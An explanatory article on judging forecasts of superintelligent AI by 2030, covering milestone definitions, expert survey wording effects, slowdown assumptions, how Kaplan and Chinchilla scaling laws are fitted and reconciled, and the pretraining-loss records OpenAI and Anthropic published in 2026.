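# Will superintelligent AI be built by 2030? How to judge the forecasts and the scaling laws behind them

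## Define superintelligence, the deadline and the measures of progress

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Human-level AI would be a milestone on the way there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts of human-level AI shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term. Some forecasters now expect superintelligence by 2030. "By 2030" means before the end of 31 December 2030, though some people use it to mean before 1 January 2030. In December 2026 that one-year difference is a quarter of the time left, so it is worth checking which deadline a forecast uses.

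Many of these forecasts rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a language model's prediction error as a function of its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the timing question into how much computing power will exist at a given date and what abilities it will produce. Computing power has grown steadily for a decade or more, so extrapolating it is fairly straightforward. Predicting the resulting abilities is much harder, and scaling laws are among the few quantitative tools for doing so. They have held with surprising regularity, but no accepted theory explains why they hold or when they will stop.

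### The milestones

The older name for the goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has become too vague to use in forecasts. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine.

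The nonprofit AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term and uses a series of narrower milestones, each with its own test. Two later updates define two of these milestones more plainly, by what a company would choose to give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder this way, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher.

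| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | It also picks and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member matched the top researcher |
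| Superintelligent AI Researcher | It is far beyond the best human at AI research | Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
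| Superintelligence | It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In 95% of those jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The AI Futures Project requires a Superintelligent AI Researcher to be twice as far above a company's top researcher as that researcher is above the median, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, which is roughly one person in 740. The AI must then be another 6 above that, or 9 in all, a level that about one person in ten billion billion would reach in a normal distribution. No such person has ever lived, which is why the project imagines sampling researchers from parallel Earths. The definition is exact, but nobody could check it by hiring people to compare. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is probably the highest level at which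 a direct comparison with humans would settle whether an AI qualifies.

Other writers define superintelligence differently. Genewein and colleagues set a bar that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would not meet. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the term more loosely, and at one point applies it even to a system that can fully automate AI research. Because definitions differ this much, two forecasters could agree on every event of the next four years and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived.

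The same forecasters also change their definitions over time. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work by the same project, used as its first milestone a "superhuman coder" that had to match the best human coder, work faster, and be cheap enough to run in many copies. The Automated Coder has a weaker efficiency requirement. Anyone comparing the project's 2025 and 2026 dates to see whether it has grown more or less confident has to correct for this difference first.

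### Built, released and felt in the economy

A company can build a system long before releasing it, and its effects may not appear in economic statistics until long after release. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets with different timelines, and they attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to confusing these targets.

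The gap between building a model and releasing it can already be measured. Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before releasing it on 7 April. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about 5 points on the chart's capability index between late February and late September. The AI Futures Project gives a rate of about 15 points a year for the similar Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. If the chart's index rises at the same rate, a 5-point lead is about four months.

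The delay between building a model and releasing it could grow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies have this fear, so a very capable model might exist for a long time without a public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to shorten the delay with a rule that does not yet exist: no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days.

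Economic effects come later still, and some definitions depend on them. Transformative AI, a term common in older forecasts, means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The question here is whether superintelligence will be built by 2030, so a system finished in November 2030 would count even if that year's economic data looked ordinary and the public didn't learn of it until months later.

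### How wording moves the answer

In the best-known example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading venues. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, to which they fitted a curve, and they then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

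That is a gap of 69 years between two nearly identical milestones. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but in both questions Grace and colleagues had told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues list people ignoring this instruction as one possible cause of the gap. They also note that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, and that the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. They do not know which cause matters most.

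The gap also appeared in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, defined identically for both groups, the first group reached 50% after 34 years and the second after 17. It seems that many respondents had no settled date in mind and that their answers depended a good deal on how the question was asked.

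The answers have also held up poorly. The same researchers thought it would be 27 years before AI had a 50% chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite an AI-built proof from OpenAI for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

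Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence. High-level machine intelligence is harder to reach in one way, since it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but easier in another, since machines need only outperform human workers, even slightly. Someone who quotes 2047 against a forecast of superintelligence in 2029 is comparing answers to different questions.

### Whether anyone slows down on purpose

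Forecasts can also differ in what they assume about policy. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that it had been unclear about this. Its documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none. Its forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

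This matters because a slowdown is a real possibility. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. A group can forecast an early date and campaign for a later one without contradicting itself, as long as readers know that the forecast is conditional.

Turning a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown into an overall forecast requires estimates of how likely a slowdown is and how likely superintelligence would be if one happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Someone planning a pension fund needs this overall figure, but someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 60%, because the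 overall figure already includes a guess about that decision. If an alarming forecast helps bring about a slowdown and superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2030, the forecaster may still have been right about what would have happened without one.

### Tokens, training and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests. Raschka (2026),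 in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). People also use the word loosely for chips and data centres. *Effective* compute adds the gains from better methods. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, each operation counts as three. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

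The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average. Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8:

- −ln 0.5 = 0.693
- −ln 0.25 = 1.386
- −ln 0.8 = 0.223

The sum is 2.303, and dividing by three gives a loss of 0.768. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^0.768, or about 2.15. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

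The token with probability 0.25 accounts for 60% of the total. Low probabilities add heavily to the loss, so a model can lower it a good deal by improving its predictions of a few hard tokens. If the 0.25 rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the loss drops to 0.536. Loss also depends on the text, since some text is easier to predict, and on how the model splits that text into tokens. Two losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

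It also measures prediction. Raschka points out that although it has closely tracked people's sense of how good models are, it does not count solved tasks. Every milestone in the table above is about tasks.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. The simplest power law relating loss to compute is L = a × C^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements.

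Take an invented example in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 20%. A loss of 2.00 falls to 1.60, then 1.28, then 1.02. On ordinary axes the curve flattens quickly, and a reader might conclude that progress had stalled. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal *ratios*, so each tenfold step to the right lowers the point by the same distance, and the points form a straight line. The algebra gives the same result: taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into log L = log a − b log C, the equation of a line with slope −b. Here b is about 0.097. (Real fits usually add a constant, the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. The straight line then describes only the part of the loss above that floor.)

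Halving the loss in this example takes about 1,300 times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the loss still falls by 20% a year for as long as both the growth and the scaling law last. A forecast of rapid progress can therefore be consistent with severe diminishing returns.

The first step in judging such a forecast is to fit a scaling law and compare its predictions with the training losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The second is to examine the proposed explanations for the laws, how far the laws can be extrapolated, and how a lower loss turns into abilities. The third is to estimate how fast compute, data and money can grow by 2030 and how much AI speeds up its own development. The last step, which depends on the others, is to weigh the published forecasts and consider what to do while the answer stays uncertain.

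## Fit a scaling law and calculate what it predicts

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it estimates the result beforehand from cheap runs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a series of small models that differ in size, in amount of training data or in both, and keep the rest of the training method the same.
2. Record the loss that each model reaches on text it has not seen before.
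3. Choose a functional form, meaning a formula with a few unknown constants.
4. Find the constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses.
5. Calculate the loss of a much larger model, then train that model and compare.

Only the fifth step tests the formula, because a formula with enough constants can closely fit almost any set of points. Researchers usually measure the error as the percentage difference between the predicted and measured loss. MIT News described a 2025 project that fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 existing models and compared them this way.

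### Four studies from 2017 to 2023

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) is a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu. The researchers trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset, the largest roughly 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, so real models gained much less from extra data than theorists expected. The paper also describes three stages of learning. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, then its error follows the power law, and eventually the error levels off at a floor, which the researchers never reached on a real application.

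Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They recommended using extra compute mostly to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens.

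Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they used as much compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

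OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known advance prediction. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, and the measured loss fell on the fitted curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports, in its survey of published scaling laws, that the points on OpenAI's chart span about ten orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation.

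### The Chinchilla formula

Most later work starts from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which they estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

- **E** is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable: after "My sister's name is", even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability over many names.
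- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from limited size. A small model falls short of the ideal predictor however long it trains. Doubling the parameters removes 21% of this term.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from limited training. The model has seen only a finite sample of text and has had only so many chances to adjust its parameters. Doubling the tokens removes 18% of this term.

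### Splitting a compute budget

For each token in training, a model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimated training compute as six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND.

With C fixed, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives the loss as a function of N alone:

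L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises, so the loss has a minimum somewhere in between. To find it, take the derivative with respect to N, set it to zero and multiply by N:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more data. If the two gains differed, moving compute from one to the other would help. Solving for N and D gives

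N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the constants above, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the split in two ways that do not need the formula. First, they plotted the training curves of all their models together and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. These methods gave exponents for N of 0.50 and 0.49, so "equal proportion" is a fair summary of all three estimates. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

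Predicted loss changes little near the best model size. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula puts the optimum at about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. That model is less than half Chinchilla's size, but its predicted loss is only 0.007 lower. The constants above are rounded, and using more decimal places moves the optimum to about 40 billion parameters. The formula is therefore a better guide to the loss a budget can achieve than to the exact model to build.

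### Ten and a hundred times the compute

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), is a convenient starting point. The parameter term is 406.4/N^0.34 = 406.4/4,868 = 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/D^0.28 = 410.7/2,517 = 0.163. Adding both to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, N and D can each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, and with a hundred times the compute, each can grow tenfold.

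| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
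| **Total loss** | **1.94** | **1.86** | **1.81** |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total by under 4%, and the next by under 3%, but the part above the floor shrinks by 29% each time. With the best possible split of compute, that part falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.154), so halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. A forecaster can make the same prediction look trivial by quoting only the change in the total, or dramatic by quoting only the change above the floor.

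Using compute better can matter as much as using more of it. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. It predicts about the same loss for a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens, which would take a quarter of Chinchilla's compute.

The floor also matters a great deal for extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, so their law for compute is a pure power law. Its exponent of 0.05 cuts the *whole* loss by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 1.94, that would give 1.73 and then 1.54, well below Hoffmann's floor, though this is only an illustration because the two teams used different data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* found that nearly all studies that omit the floor report an exponent near 0.05. Over a limited range of small models, a formula without a floor can fit about as well as one with it, and their predictions diverge only at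 larger scale. In a test in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50, about seven times the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table.

The formula's floor is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the constants and found a floor of about 1.82, which is above the last total in the table.

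### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 in Kaplan's rule and as C^0.50 in Hoffmann's. For a hundredfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times larger, while Hoffmann's gives one 10 times larger. Both teams trained transformers on web text and had clean data.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate was still high when they measured the loss of a short run, which made that loss higher than it needed to be.

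This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time. On a large dataset of web text, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
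| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Use a constant learning rate, but tune it, the batch size and an optimizer setting for each model size | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's own unadjusted figure was 0.88. The 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.)

The last layer converts a model's internal numbers into a probability for each token. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the largest models that Porian and colleagues trained and by about 90% for the smallest. Because the error shrinks with scale, it changes the slope of the fitted line. The warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, also distorted the slope. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, but at low budgets small models would ideally have finished training before it ended. These models needed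 extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made data look too important at the small end of the range and model size look too important as compute grew. The fixed batch size, meaning the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, left the smallest models with only a few hundred adjustments.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a related answer by assuming that the Chinchilla formula was correct. They used it to generate artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, then counted parameters as Kaplan had, leaving out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a model with 10 million other parameters, the embedding makes up about half the total. The artificial data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, though the formula implies 0.46 to 0.51. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models and got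 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

The two explanations only partly overlap. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and so recovered the adjusted 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88. There is little doubt, though, that the Chinchilla rule is better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the Chinchilla analysis in various ways and confirmed its guidance. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of networks whose units exchange brief pulses, found an exponent of 0.75, close to Kaplan's 0.73, when it left out the embedding as Kaplan had.

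A scaling law can fit its data closely and still be wrong. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's exponent, the line explained more than 99% of the variation in the points (R² of 0.998 and 0.999 on two datasets), so a forecaster looking only at the fit would have had no reason to doubt it. But Kaplan's team had made mistakes in how they trained and measured the smallest models, and developers went on to build several very large models with too many parameters for the amount of training data.

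### What the studies of 2026 add

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws fitted to models of just 4 to 34 million parameters can be accurate, although many researchers had dismissed that range as unreliable. They found that success depends mainly on tuning the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one appeared but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune, and the share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues still advise care in extrapolating, because small errors compound.

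They also found that how you count parameters makes little difference, which seems to conflict with Pearce and Song. The results may differ partly because Lourie and colleagues studied how well a law predicts the loss, which is easier to get right than the split.

The usual way to find the split is to fit a parabola to each valley, as DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all done. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives slightly wrong answers even on artificial data with no noise, because the valleys are not quite parabolas. On the data that Meta published for its Llama 3 model, the method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. The valley is shallow at that scale too, so using the higher count would waste only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, by Czech and colleagues' estimate.

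Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a problem in the formula itself. It adds the penalty for limited size to the penalty for limited data, as if the two had nothing to do with each other. In hundreds of training runs, Videau and colleagues found that they interact: increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects imply. The Chinchilla formula was accurate for balanced models and erred by several percent for lopsided ones, such as small models with a great deal of data. Companies build such models on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. The proposed repair adds one constant, k:

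L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, the new form reduces to the Chinchilla formula. On one set of runs, the new form cut the error in predicting the loss of the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. That improvement is important because 5% of a loss of 1.9 is about 0.1, and in the example above a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than that. On a second set of runs, the error for the largest models fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. When fitted to the same runs, the two formulas also recommend increasingly different numbers of tokens per parameter as scale grows, and they differ a hundredfold at the scale of the largest current models. The best split between parameters and tokens at that scale is still an open question.

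Another weakness of the Chinchilla formula, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, is that it gives the same prediction for a trillion fresh tokens as for a hundred billion tokens used ten times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds a factor for how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. In models of 14 to 600 million parameters, that value depended on the model's size and on how many such tokens it had already used, and the benefit levelled off. Anyone using the table above for a future model is therefore assuming 14 trillion tokens of fresh text.

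Advance predictions of the loss have nevertheless remained accurate. The study of spiking networks predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model with ten times the compute of any in its fit, and measured 2.76. Marin Community, an open research project, ran a much larger test with its Delphi suite (*delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* is the page for one of the models). The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The team registered its forecast for that model in advance, fitted it using 1/300 of the compute the run used, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Unlike OpenAI, it has published the models and the data, so other people can check the claim.

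### One recipe, one dataset

Delphi's success also shows how narrow a scaling law is. The forecast covered models that differed only in scale. They all used the same network design, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), rule for setting the learning rate, way of splitting text into tokens and mixture of three data sources.

The exponent for model size carries over to a different dataset better than the constants in a fitted law do. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their valley method on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, close to the original 0.49. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants depended on the vocabulary and on how the text was split, and had no fundamental meaning. So the 2022 formula can't be expected to give the actual loss of another company's model.

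Better methods also change the curve. Hestness and colleagues found that improved designs lowered the error by the same proportion at every scale and did not change the exponent. If that held in general, a better method would multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. But Porian and colleagues found that the benefit varied with scale. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to 0.5 but hardly helped the largest, while gradually lowering the learning rate helped more as compute grew. An improvement measured on small models may therefore shrink or grow at full scale.

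This limits how useful a scaling law is for a 2030 forecast. A law fitted today estimates how much models trained with today's pretraining recipe would improve with more compute. Developers will probably replace that recipe several times in four years, and they will also spend compute on reinforcement learning, which needs its own scaling laws.

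## Read the training-loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, the leading AI companies mostly kept the losses of their largest models secret, so outsiders had to check scaling laws on smaller or openly published models. OpenAI published its training-loss record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. In both records, loss fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years, whereas a scaling law for a fixed training recipe predicts a gradual slowdown.

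### Two records in different units

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. Each loss is for a base model, which has finished pretraining but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured all the losses on the same sample of code from its own codebase.

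overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the 0.76 model.

The choice of test text is sensible. Models can memorise code from the public internet, and a memorised file makes a model look like a better predictor than it is. OpenAI's staff know that their own code isn't public. They have relied on it for years, and in a discussion of an earlier model that the notes *GPT 4.5* quote, one of them joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

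Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference is partly that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

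*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 240 for each. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, the loss is 0.80. If the other's splits it into 250, the loss is 0.96. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but one company's test text might still be easier to predict than the other's. So if Anthropic's latest loss were lower than OpenAI's, that would not show which company had the better base model.

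### The break in February 2026

In METR's analysis of the OpenAI data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left out an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR later gave a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

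Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

The line before 2026 misleadingly shows slow, steady progress. Its slope of 0.022 a year adds up to roughly 0.08 over the three to four years it covers, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was that large, and the record is close to flat afterward. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's products improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through post-training. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI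 Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, is the exception. Don't Worry About the Vase puts its loss close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI had already reached a loss in early 2025 that its main line of models did not reach until after the break. A chart of the lowest loss so far, instead of the loss of each release, would place part of the fall a year earlier and show a gentler bend.

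With a fixed recipe, the loss should fall by less each year if effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Under a scaling law of the form L = E + k × C^(−b), where E is the floor, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, as in the Chinchilla example. OpenAI's curve of loss against time got steeper instead of flattening.

The formula also gives the size of the anomaly. Let g be the yearly growth rate of effective compute, measured as the change in its natural logarithm. Differentiating the formula with respect to time gives

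dL/dt = −b × g × (L − E)

METR's two lines meet at the break, so L is the same on both sides. If the exponent b and the floor E are also the same on both sides, whatever their values, then everything on the right side of the equation cancels except g, which must have risen by a factor of 7.1.

It is much more natural to assume that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year since February 2026, which means it grew only about 1.4-fold a year before then, or between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold if METR's wider range is right. Tenfold growth a year before February would require more than ten-million-fold growth a year afterwards, which is not believable. So the slow growth before February is what needs explaining. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed its recipe so much that b or E changed, in which case the old scaling law no longer applies.

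### Could the measurements be wrong?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its sample of test code is small.

One candidate is the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same one, but OpenAI switched to another with GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the switch would hide real progress in 2024 and make the line before the break too flat.

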